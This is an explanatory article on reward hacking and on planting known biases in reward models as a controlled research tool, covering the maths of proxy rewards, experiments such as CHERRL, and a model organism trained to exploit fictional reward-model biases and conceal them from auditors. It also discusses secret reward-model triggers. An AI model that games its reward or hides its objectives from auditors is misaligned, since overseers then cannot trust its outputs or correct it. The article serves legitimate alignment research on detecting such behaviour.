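# Planting known biases in reward models as a controlled source of reward error

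## Reward models and the difference between proxy and true reward

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Developers use this score to train a language model, which learns to write answers that score well. They want the score to track quality, but reward models also pick up unintended biases. Some researchers now add a bias deliberately so that they know exactly where it makes the score wrong.

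Length is the clearest example. Suppose a user asks why bread rises. One answer takes 60 words to explain that yeast makes carbon dioxide and that the gluten in the dough traps it. Another takes 120 words to give the same explanation, restate it and offer further help. A baker would call them equally correct and useful, but the reward model gives the short answer 3.0 and the long one 4.0. Reward models often behave this way, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which defines length bias as giving long responses high scores regardless of how helpful they actually are.

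*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) models the error by treating a score as the sum of a quality part and a part proportional to length. The bread scores fit this formula if both answers earn 2.0 for quality and each word adds a sixtieth of a point. A real reward model returns only the total, not the two parts.

### Training on pairs of answers

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater reads two answers to one prompt and picks the better one, and the dataset records the choice. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual construction: developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links those numbers to the raters' choices:

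$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. If A is the long bread answer and B the short one, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so scores of 104 for A and 103 for B would also give about 0.73. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

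Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. This can teach the model the raters' biases. Suppose raters compared 100 pairs of equally good answers and picked the longer one 73 times. The average loss is lowest when the longer answer scores ln(73/27), or about 1 point, above the shorter. So the reward model in the bread example may have minimised its loss just as intended. It would also do well on the usual test, a fresh batch of pairs from the same raters.

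A reward model can learn to favor longer answers even if no annotator prefers length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if the better answers in a dataset also tend to be more detailed or more polite, Bradley-Terry training can raise the weight of detail and politeness on all prompts, including those where they are irrelevant. The strength of the effect varies a good deal. In the dataset behind *PIKA* (2025), length and reward score correlated only mildly (r = 0.31).

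### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The *proxy reward* is the score that training optimises. The *true reward* is the score an answer deserves by the standard the designers care about. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or leave it unchanged.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, where a policy is the language model or other agent under training. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, where the true reward is 1 point for each clean room. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen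 earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, but only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Once Skalse and colleagues allow every policy that acts with some randomness, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can escape hackability only if one of the two reward functions is constant.

That standard is very demanding, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes one closer to practice. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy pushes the true reward below what that starting policy achieved. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. But a policy that optimises average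 speed learns to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

The definitions classify the bread answers differently. If a policy doubles the length of everything it writes and quality stays the same, the true reward has not fallen, so neither formal definition counts the change as hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do count it, because they require only that the biased part of the score rises while the true reward fails to rise. The broader definition is more useful for research on bias, since a policy can do nothing but add padding for a whole training run without getting any worse.

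### How developers use the score

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-n* selection, which involves no training. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. If 16 answers are equally good and the reward model adds a sixtieth of a point per word, best-of-16 returns the longest.

In *reinforcement learning* the policy itself changes. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each answer than the starting model did. Two algorithms are common. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far a single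 update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of one answer, $m$ is the average score in its group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. Suppose four equally good answers, two short and two long, score 3, 3, 4 and 4. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the short answers get −1 and the long ones +1. If the length bonus were 0.1 points instead of 1, the standard deviation would shrink in proportion and the long answers would still get +1. Among answers of equal quality, a tiny bias therefore affects training as much as a large one. Answers in real groups also differ in quality, which weakens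 the effect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, notes that a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation.

It is not entirely clear how much the KL penalty helps. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model as the true reward and optimised policies against weaker proxies. The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the fall is known as overoptimisation. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting point. In a similar set-up, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy with no penalty fell from a true reward of 16.37 to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The two results are compatible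 if the penalty works mainly by limiting how far the policy moves, and does little to increase the true reward at a given distance.

The safe KL distance also grows slowly with data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward that is proportional to the square root of the KL distance or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons therefore add only a fixed amount to the KL distance at which this limit stops rising. Their experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters fit the predicted shape well.

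*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the chosen and rejected answers. The policy's log-probability for an answer, relative to the starting model's, replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy therefore learns any bias in the raters' choices directly. DPO can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve fitted to ordinary reward models also described DPO-type methods, and that correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

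For open-ended tasks, many developers now use *rubric scoring*, in which a second language model, the judge, scores the answer against a written list of criteria. The judge is a reward model in the broad sense, and it has its own biases. Wang and colleagues write its score as the sum of the true reward, a bias term, and noise.

### Random error and systematic error

The last two terms affect training very differently. Noise is random error, unrelated to the answer's content and as likely to raise a score as to lower it. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, its average over 10,000 answers is typically about 0.01 points. A 1-point bonus for long answers is systematic error, and its average over 10,000 long answers is still 1 point. Gradient updates average over many answers, so the noise mostly cancels and the bonus accumulates.

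The same holds one stage earlier, among the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose judgment shifts under stressful work. Independent shifts around a stable preference act like extra label noise, and their effect shrinks as the dataset grows. A lasting shift in one direction still biases the data however large the dataset gets, even if the raters never influence each other. The paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit plan. It does not show that stressful work causes such shifts, but the statistical point holds whatever their cause.

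Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors in a controlled test. They trained small models on sums of three to six decimal numbers, using a checker that was meant to give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. With random errors, the checker accepted half of all wrong answers or rejected half of all correct ones. With systematic errors, it accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems after training.

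| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the models opened with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but once every answer received full reward, they had nothing more to learn from. When it rewarded "python", they drifted into writing code-like text with an arbitrary number at the end. A policy has to find an error before it can exploit it. When the checker accepted wrong answers only within a certain range of lengths, the models mostly failed to aim for that range, and the error only slowed training.

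Random error can also reduce performance, as the OLMo column shows. Among the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, one Qwen model lost only about 4 points when experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. Noise in the preference labels can be worse than noise in the score. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) flipped 30% of the labels at random before training a reward model, and the resulting policy had a win rate of 48.7%, against 74.3% with clean labels. Its quality score also declined late in training. A plausible reason is that a reward model stays fixed after it fits the noisy labels, so it repeats the same errors, and random error in the labels becomes systematic error in the score.

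### Why a rising score is hard to interpret

With an ordinary reward model, nobody can use the training curve to sort out these errors, for three reasons that Wang and colleagues identify. The true reward is unobservable, so a rising score may reflect better answers or better exploitation of the reward model. Several biases act together, so even an obvious failure rarely has one identifiable cause. Nobody knows when hacking began, so nobody can check whether a warning method detected it in time.

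In *ConRub-Med* (2026), a paper on training for medical questions, runs in which the judge could only grant credit reached training rewards of 0.780 to 0.802 and averaged 49.26 on medical benchmarks. Runs in which the judge also deducted credit for incorrect content reached a lower training reward, about 0.752, but averaged 51.51 on the benchmarks. The paper suggests that longer answers touch more criteria and so collect more credit, some of it for unsupported claims. That explanation is reasonable, but the training rewards are not directly comparable, because the rule with deductions would give the same answers lower scores.

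Outside measures can also mislead. In one experiment in *SanSi* (2026), training barely changed the share of a question-answering model's replies that a grader judged correct, which went from 37.0% to 37.5%. But the share that matched the reference answer word for word fell from 32.5% to 9.6%. Training had also lengthened the replies from 2.6 words to 5.5.

The usual way around this is to compare the proxy with a gold reward model, an approach from Gao, Schulman and Hilton that Aouad and colleagues also used. The comparison shows how far the proxy has drifted but not which feature caused the drift, and the gold model is itself a learned reward model with its own errors. Laidlaw and colleagues decided against training a language model on their stand-in for the true reward because, with enough optimisation, policies could hack that too. To plant a bias, researchers instead choose the error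 first, add it to a score, and keep the original score for comparison.

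## What a planted bias is and what it makes known

A planted bias is a specific preference that experimenters deliberately put into a proxy reward. The simplest way to do this is to add a bonus to an existing score:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \alpha \, b(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The *clean reward* $r$ is the score before the bonus, and $\tilde r$ is the proxy reward. The function $b$ equals 1 if the answer has the *bias feature* and 0 if it doesn't. The *bias strength* $\alpha$ is the number of points the feature adds.

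Suppose the feature is the opening phrase "Great question!" and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The short bread answer has a clean reward of 2.0. If adding the phrase doesn't change the answer's quality, the clean reward is still 2.0, but the proxy reward is 2.5. Wang and colleagues use this formula in CHERRL, a training environment in which one language-model judge supplies $r$ and another supplies $b$.

With a planted bias, experimenters choose $b$ before training starts and can look for the feature in any answer. They can then see when the policy began to use the feature and check whether a method meant to find the bias has found the right one. The formula alone doesn't define a planted bias, because one could subtract the true reward from any proxy and call the remainder $b$.

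### Three grades of knowledge

Experimenters who plant a bias always know which feature they meant to reward, but how much they know about the true reward varies a lot between experiments. Readers can easily overlook this difference.

Researchers know most when a program or simulator computes the true reward exactly. In the arithmetic test by Egashira and colleagues, for example, a program can identify wrong sums even when the faulty checker accepts them. But exact checking limits the subject matter to tasks such as arithmetic and code with unit tests, because programs can't measure how good advice is.

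The reference in CHERRL is a clean reward from a judge that has its own faults. Wang and colleagues say that "unbiased" means only that nobody has added the target bonus, and they treat the clean score as an "operational reference" for quality. If the judge scores long answers higher, a policy can raise the clean reward by padding. Because the clean reward is part of what training optimises, training can also reward the policy for exploiting the judge's faults, and the clean reward may become a less reliable measure of quality as training goes on. The experimenters know the gap between proxy and clean reward exactly, since it is $\alpha b$ by construction. But a language model also decides whether an answer has the target feature, and if it mistakes ordinary politeness for flattery, the policy earns the bonus for politeness.

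Experimenters know least when they plant the bias through training data. For example, they might relabel comparisons so that flattering answers win more often, then train a reward model on the result. They know which way they pushed the score but not how far it moved, so they have to measure $\alpha$. One way is to score counterfactual pairs, two answers to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature. They also have no clean score for comparison unless they train a second reward model on the unaltered labels, and that model may differ from the first in other ways too.

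Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same labelled comparisons, and that a larger dataset doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the flattering answers in the altered data also tend to be long, the reward model may give some of the bonus to length instead. Two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, because KL-penalised training depends on the size of the score differences as well as the ranking.

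### What the bonus does to the policy

When $\alpha$ and $b$ are known, it is possible to work out what the bonus should do. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the price of moving away from it. The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

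The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the optimum takes each answer's probability under the starting model and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. The objective for any policy equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$, and that divergence is zero only if the policy is $\pi^*$. (That paper and several others use $\beta$ for the inverse of the quantity here, so a large $\beta$ there means strong optimisation.)

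Now divide the possible answers to a prompt into those with the feature and those without. The bonus multiplies the weight of every answer with the feature by $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ and leaves the other weights alone. The odds of the feature, meaning the probability that an answer has it divided by the probability that it doesn't, therefore change by the same factor:

$$\text{odds with the bonus} = e^{\alpha/\beta} \times \text{odds at the clean optimum}$$

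The clean optimum is the best policy for the clean reward at the same $\beta$. If the feature is unrelated to quality, training on the clean reward doesn't change how often the feature appears, so the starting model's odds of producing it can replace the clean optimum's odds.

Suppose 2% of the starting model's answers open with "Great question!", and let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\beta$ be 0.1. The starting odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Training multiplies these odds by $e^5$, about 148, which gives odds of 3.03, so about 75% of the trained model's answers open with the phrase.

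Only the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ matters here. As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying a reward by a number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by the same number. With $\beta$ at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same half-point bonus would raise the phrase's frequency from 2% to only about 5%. A bias strength is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenters also report the KL coefficient $\beta$ and the scale of the clean reward.

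The starting frequency matters too. If one answer in 100,000 has the feature, the factor of 148 raises its share to only 0.15%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency of models to endorse a user's false beliefs. They derive a general formula in which the change in a feature's share is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its share under the starting model, so a feature that is nearly absent or nearly universal changes little. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity also explains why no hacking appeared in two of their eight settings.

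Real training only approximates the formula. Shapira and colleagues expect PPO to come close when it runs nearly to convergence with a flexible enough model. GRPO is harder to compare with the formula because it rescales the scores in each group, so the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ that training applies differs from the one in the settings file.

Aouad and colleagues approximated the optimum without training by sampling 8,192 answers per prompt from the starting model and reweighting them by the exponential factor. They did this to check their scaling results, but the method would also work for previewing a planted bonus. A feature with a 2% base rate would appear in about 164 of the 8,192 answers, which is enough to reweight, but one with a base rate of one in 100,000 would usually be missing from the sample.

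### When the bonus lowers the true reward

These calculations treat the clean reward as the true reward. In the example, three quarters of answers end up opening with a flattering phrase, but the average true reward at a given $\beta$ is the same as it would be without the bonus. This holds if the phrase is independent of quality under the starting model, because each answer's weight then splits into one factor for its quality and another for the phrase, and training changes the mix of qualities exactly as it would have without the bonus.

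The average proxy reward is about 0.38 points above the average clean reward. A plot of the two curves would show a large gap even though the bonus had not reduced quality, because the gap measures how much bonus the policy collects. A gap alone is therefore not evidence of harm.

The bonus moves the policy further from the starting model. Raising the phrase's frequency from 2% to 75% adds about 2.4 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). At $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the penalised objective for the clean reward by 0.24. Whether that is a real loss depends on the penalty's purpose. If developers use it to preserve good behaviour in the starting model that the reward doesn't measure, extra movement is a risk. But in this example, all of the extra movement goes into one harmless phrase.

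Independence is a stronger condition than equal average quality. Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high-scoring answers can make a feature more common even if answers with that feature score worse on average. Suppose every answer without the phrase has a clean reward of 1.0, while those with it are split evenly between 0.5 and 1.4, for an average of 0.95. Clean training at $\beta = 0.1$ still raises the share of answers with the phrase from 2% to about 36%, because it shifts probability toward the answers that score 1.4. An experimenter who compared only the start and end of a biased run would wrongly attribute that rise to the bonus. A matching run with $\alpha$ set to zero shows how much of the rise would have happened without the bonus.

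Now suppose the phrase does lower the true reward, by 0.3 points wherever it appears, and nothing else about quality depends on it. At the clean optimum, its odds are multiplied by $e^{-3}$, and only 0.1% of answers have it. With the bonus, the phrase's net effect on the score is +0.2, so its odds are multiplied by $e^2$ and 13% of answers have it. The average true reward is then lower than at the clean optimum by 0.3 × (0.131 − 0.001), or about 0.04.

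Repeating the calculation for other costs, with the same base rate, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, gives these values:

| Cost of the feature in true reward | Share at the clean optimum | Share with the bonus | Loss of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 75% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 53% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 29% | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 13% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 2% | 0.01 |

The loss is largest for features that lower answer quality by a moderate amount. Features that lower it slightly become common but do little damage each time, while those that lower it a lot stay less common because the drop in quality offsets most of their bonus. The loss also depends heavily on how hard training optimises. If $\beta$ falls to 0.05, a feature that lowers quality by 0.3 reaches 53% of answers, and the loss is 0.16 instead of 0.04. A planted bias may therefore look harmless at one setting only because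 training stopped early.

A bonus on a feature that does not itself lower true reward can still reduce the gain in true reward if the amount of optimisation is limited. Suppose the developers fix the total KL divergence at 2 nats instead of fixing $\beta$, and quality is normally distributed under the starting model with a standard deviation of 0.2. Without a bonus, optimisation raises true reward by 0.40. With the half-point bonus on a feature that appears in 2% of the starting model's responses, about half of the KL divergence comes from making the feature more frequent, and true reward rises by only 0.29.

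The same thing happens in best-of-n selection, where the budget is the number of samples. Suppose each of 16 answers has a 2% chance of containing the phrase, and the bonus is so large that an answer with the phrase always wins. In about 28% of cases, at least one answer contains it, and usually just one. The system then returns that answer regardless of its quality, and the other 15 are wasted. If quality follows a normal distribution, the average gain from best-of-16 falls from 1.77 standard deviations to 1.30, even though the phrase is unrelated to quality.

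A planted bias lowers the true reward only if its feature conflicts with quality or competes with it for a limited amount of optimisation. Planting a harmless phrase can show how quickly a policy picks up a feature, but it is a poor test of whether a safeguard protects quality, because the phrase may not lower quality even without the safeguard.

### Errors that resemble planted biases

Experimenters also add other kinds of error to rewards on purpose, and random label flips are a common choice. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a larger one, both without label noise and with 25% noise to imitate disagreement among raters. The amount of error is known, but the flips don't depend on any feature that $b$ could mark.

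Randomly flipping labels shrinks score differences by a predictable amount. If raters prefer one answer 90% of the time and a quarter of the labels are then reversed at random, that answer wins only 70% of the time, and the score difference that best fits the labels falls from 2.2 to 0.85. At a fixed $\beta$, smaller differences mean weaker optimisation. Random flips favour no feature in expectation, but the same number of flips would plant a bias if experimenters reversed only comparisons that a flattering answer had lost.

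A proxy trained on few labels from a synthetic gold model isn't a planted bias either. Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models of 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs, and treated the larger gold model's scores as the truth. As in other gold-model comparisons, the size of the error is measurable but its cause is unknown. If a method for finding biases indicated that the proxy overvalues lists, the experimenters would have no known bias to check that result against. When a bias is planted through data, the feature is known but the reference score is usually missing.

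An experiment in the same paper comes closer. The researchers generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and scored them with a reward model. They set the true reward equal to this score except in a top slice, where they made it fall as the score rose. Even a slice of only 5% of the responses hurt plain best-of-n. From about 50 samples on, a softer rule that doesn't always take the top answer got about 10% more true reward. The researchers chose where to plant this error, but they defined it by the score and not by any property of the text, so the responses contain no bias feature for a policy to adopt or an auditor to discover.

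An attacker might add a secret trigger to a reward model, so that it gives a high score to any answer containing some odd string of characters. The formula still applies, with $b$ marking the string. But a secret trigger differs from a planted bias in that the developers don't know about it and so can't use it as a reference.

The string is also likely to be extremely rare. If the starting model writes it once in a trillion answers and $\alpha/\beta = 5$, the optimal policy writes it about once in seven billion. For the string to appear in half of all answers at $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus would have to be about 2.8 points, and training would still be very unlikely to sample the string in the first place. A trigger in the prompt changes the policy only if it raises the score of some answers more than others, because a bonus added equally to every answer cancels. Researchers can insert triggers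 themselves, and these are planted biases by the definition. But an experiment on a string that never occurs by chance is weak evidence of how a policy drifts towards length or flattery, which it already produces from time to time.

### A model trained on 52 fictional biases

The hardest case to classify is a language model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built in 2025 for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They wanted a model with a known hidden flaw so that other researchers could practise looking for it. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have. For example, the fictional reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and to Python code with variable names in an unidiomatic style, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor.

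The team generated 522,670 documents, including news stories, company memos and paper abstracts, about an imaginary Oxford study that had discovered these biases. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku further on these documents. In a multiple-choice test on the fictional facts, the model assigned an average probability of 90% to the right answers, up from 42% before this training. The model had beliefs about reward models in this sense.

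Next they trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases, first on example answers that did so and then with 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward in the second stage imitated a reward model that really had the 47 biases. It added points for each bias an answer exploited and subtracted many points if the answer mentioned such biases at all, because one of the 47 was a supposed penalty for mentioning them. The team left the other five biases out of both stages. The table shows how often the model exploited a bias when it had the opportunity.

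| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

No reward model with these biases existed, though people sometimes describe this as a study of biased reward models. For the 47 trained biases, the simulated reward is close to the formula but has no clean reward term. Marks and colleagues left out a real reward model because real ones penalise the behaviours they wanted to teach. Without one, longer training made the answers increasingly incoherent.

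The five held-out biases earned no bonus. With $\alpha$ at zero, the formula predicts no change in those behaviours unless they happen to occur alongside rewarded ones, yet their rate more than doubled after the documents. When the team repeated the training without the documents, rates of this kind of behaviour were substantially lower, so the increase seems to come from what the model had learned about reward models, combined with practice in acting on it. The held-out biases are good evidence about how a trained habit generalises, but they can't show how a policy responds to an error in its reward, because they existed only in the policy's beliefs and not in the reward.

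The study then ran a blind audit with four teams. Three had the model's weights and training data. All three found some of the fictional documents, which made up one in 10,000 of those they received, and worked out from them that the model was exploiting supposed reward-model biases. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and it failed. Real flaws may be harder to find, as the paper acknowledges, because training data rarely contains an explicit description of them.

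Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it with its training data. They reused the fictional documents but replaced the later training stages with DPO. For each prompt they sampled several answers, counted how many of the biases each one exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. They again held out five biases, and the model exploited those more often too. The behaviour spread less well to the held-out biases when they trained only on the high-scoring answers. A further round of DPO taught the model to hide what it was doing more thoroughly than the original did. One of Marks and colleagues' prompting tricks had revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples from the original model, but its success rate on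 the new model was close to zero.

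## Adding a bias to the reward score

Experimenters can leave the clean reward $r$ out of the formula $r + \alpha b$ and train on the bias alone. Singhal, Xu and colleagues did this with length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), and their policies won about as many comparisons as policies trained on real reward models.

### A reward made only of length

The experiment used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three preference datasets. WebGPT has human ratings of long answers to general questions. Stack has technical questions, with upvotes in place of ratings. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both the preferred and the rejected replies. For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained one policy with PPO on a learned reward model and another on this score:

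$$R(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1 \right|$$

Here $\text{len}(y)$ is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $L$ is the target length, which is 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. An answer of the target length scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. A wrong answer gets the same score as a correct one of the same length.

Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. The table gives each policy's win rate, with its average answer length in brackets.

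| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO on a learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length alone, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The learned reward models did not clearly beat a one-line formula. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the experiment can't rule out a modest advantage for the learned models.

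On WebGPT, the learned reward model agreed with human raters on 61.5% of pairs, while always picking the longer answer agreed on 55.7%, so the model had learned a little more than length. PPO made almost no use of this additional information on WebGPT. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the gain in learned reward remained, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

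The results also raised doubts about the win rate as a measure. On Stack, the simulated annotators may simply have preferred longer answers, since picking the longest of eight answers did nearly as well as training. Length alone doesn't explain the results on WebGPT, where answers from the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Training on length must have changed something else that the annotators liked. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. That would fit the lower win rates on WebGPT and RLCD without the penalty, but they didn't test it directly.

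*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) later tried to repair the measure by adjusting the win rate for differences in length. This raised the win rate's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. But after the adjustment, truncating bad answers could raise the score by 8.5 points. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) still has to control for length before linking a judge's preferences to any other feature.

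Some models improve even when the reward is random. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 had different outcomes after learning from identical answers with identical random rewards. The choice of prompts also matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that random rewards on a broad range of prompts caused a catastrophic loss of capability. Like random label flips, random rewards aren't a planted bias, but they call for the same caution in evaluation, because a policy can improve on a test even if its reward contained no information about quality.

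### How CHERRL combines two judges

The length-only experiment had no clean reward to compare with the proxy during training. CHERRL, the environment built by Wang and colleagues, records both.

One judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, and a second checks for the planted feature. Answers with the feature get a bonus of 0.5, so a mediocre answer that scores 0.55 on the rubric can get a reward of 1.05, more than the 1 that a perfect answer gets without the feature.

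Both judges are the same 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-27B, with different instructions. The policy is the much smaller Qwen3-4B, and training uses GRPO. Wang and colleagues planted four biases:

| Bias | What earns the bonus |
|---|---|
| Lexical | Particular words, such as "empower" in one run and a closing line with "feel free" in another |
| Tone | Blessing phrases, which appear in practice as polite or reassuring closings |
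| Self-praise | Statements that the answer is good or does what the user wanted |
| Format | A fixed structure for the whole answer, in three explicit parts |

They tried each of the four biases on two datasets, for eight settings in total. HealthBench contains open-ended medical questions with rubrics, and VerInstruct contains instructions with constraints that the answer has to satisfy.

### Dating the start of hacking

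To find the hacking onset in each run, Wang and colleagues track two quantities. One is the average gap between the proxy and clean rewards at training step $t$:

$$G(t) = \text{mean}(\tilde r - r) = \alpha \times \text{share of answers that earn the bonus}$$

The other measure, $M(t)$, is the percentage of high-scoring answers (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99) that contain the feature. Fixed text patterns are used to detect the feature here, so $M(t)$ doesn't depend on the second judge's verdict about the feature.

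The onset is the first step at which the gap and the percentage, both smoothed over five steps, pass their thresholds. Any particular threshold would be arbitrary, so Wang and colleagues use three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the percentage (15, 20, 25 and 30), and compute an onset for each of the 12 combinations. They report the most common onset, along with the earliest and latest.

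With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the gap thresholds are reached when 16%, 20% and 24% of all answers earn the bonus. Onset doesn't require the clean reward to fall, so a policy that only adopted a harmless closing phrase would reach it too. Wang and colleagues say the clean reward levelled off or fell in their hacked runs, but onset shows only when the feature spread.

$M(t)$ also overstates how common the feature is. An answer with the bonus needs a clean reward of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while an answer without it needs 0.99. The feature therefore appears in a larger share of high-scoring answers than of all answers in the run.

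To check whether people can see the features, five authors labelled 120 answers from four runs without knowing which training step each came from. At least four of the five agreed on 84% of the answers. This is good evidence that people can recognise the features consistently, but it doesn't confirm the exact onset step. Wang and colleagues also use the onsets as ground truth for comparing methods that detect hacking.

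### Six runs with hacking and two without

Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. The odds ratio in the last column measures how often the feature occurred alongside good answers early in training.

| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Earliest to latest | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
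| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Format | None | – | – |
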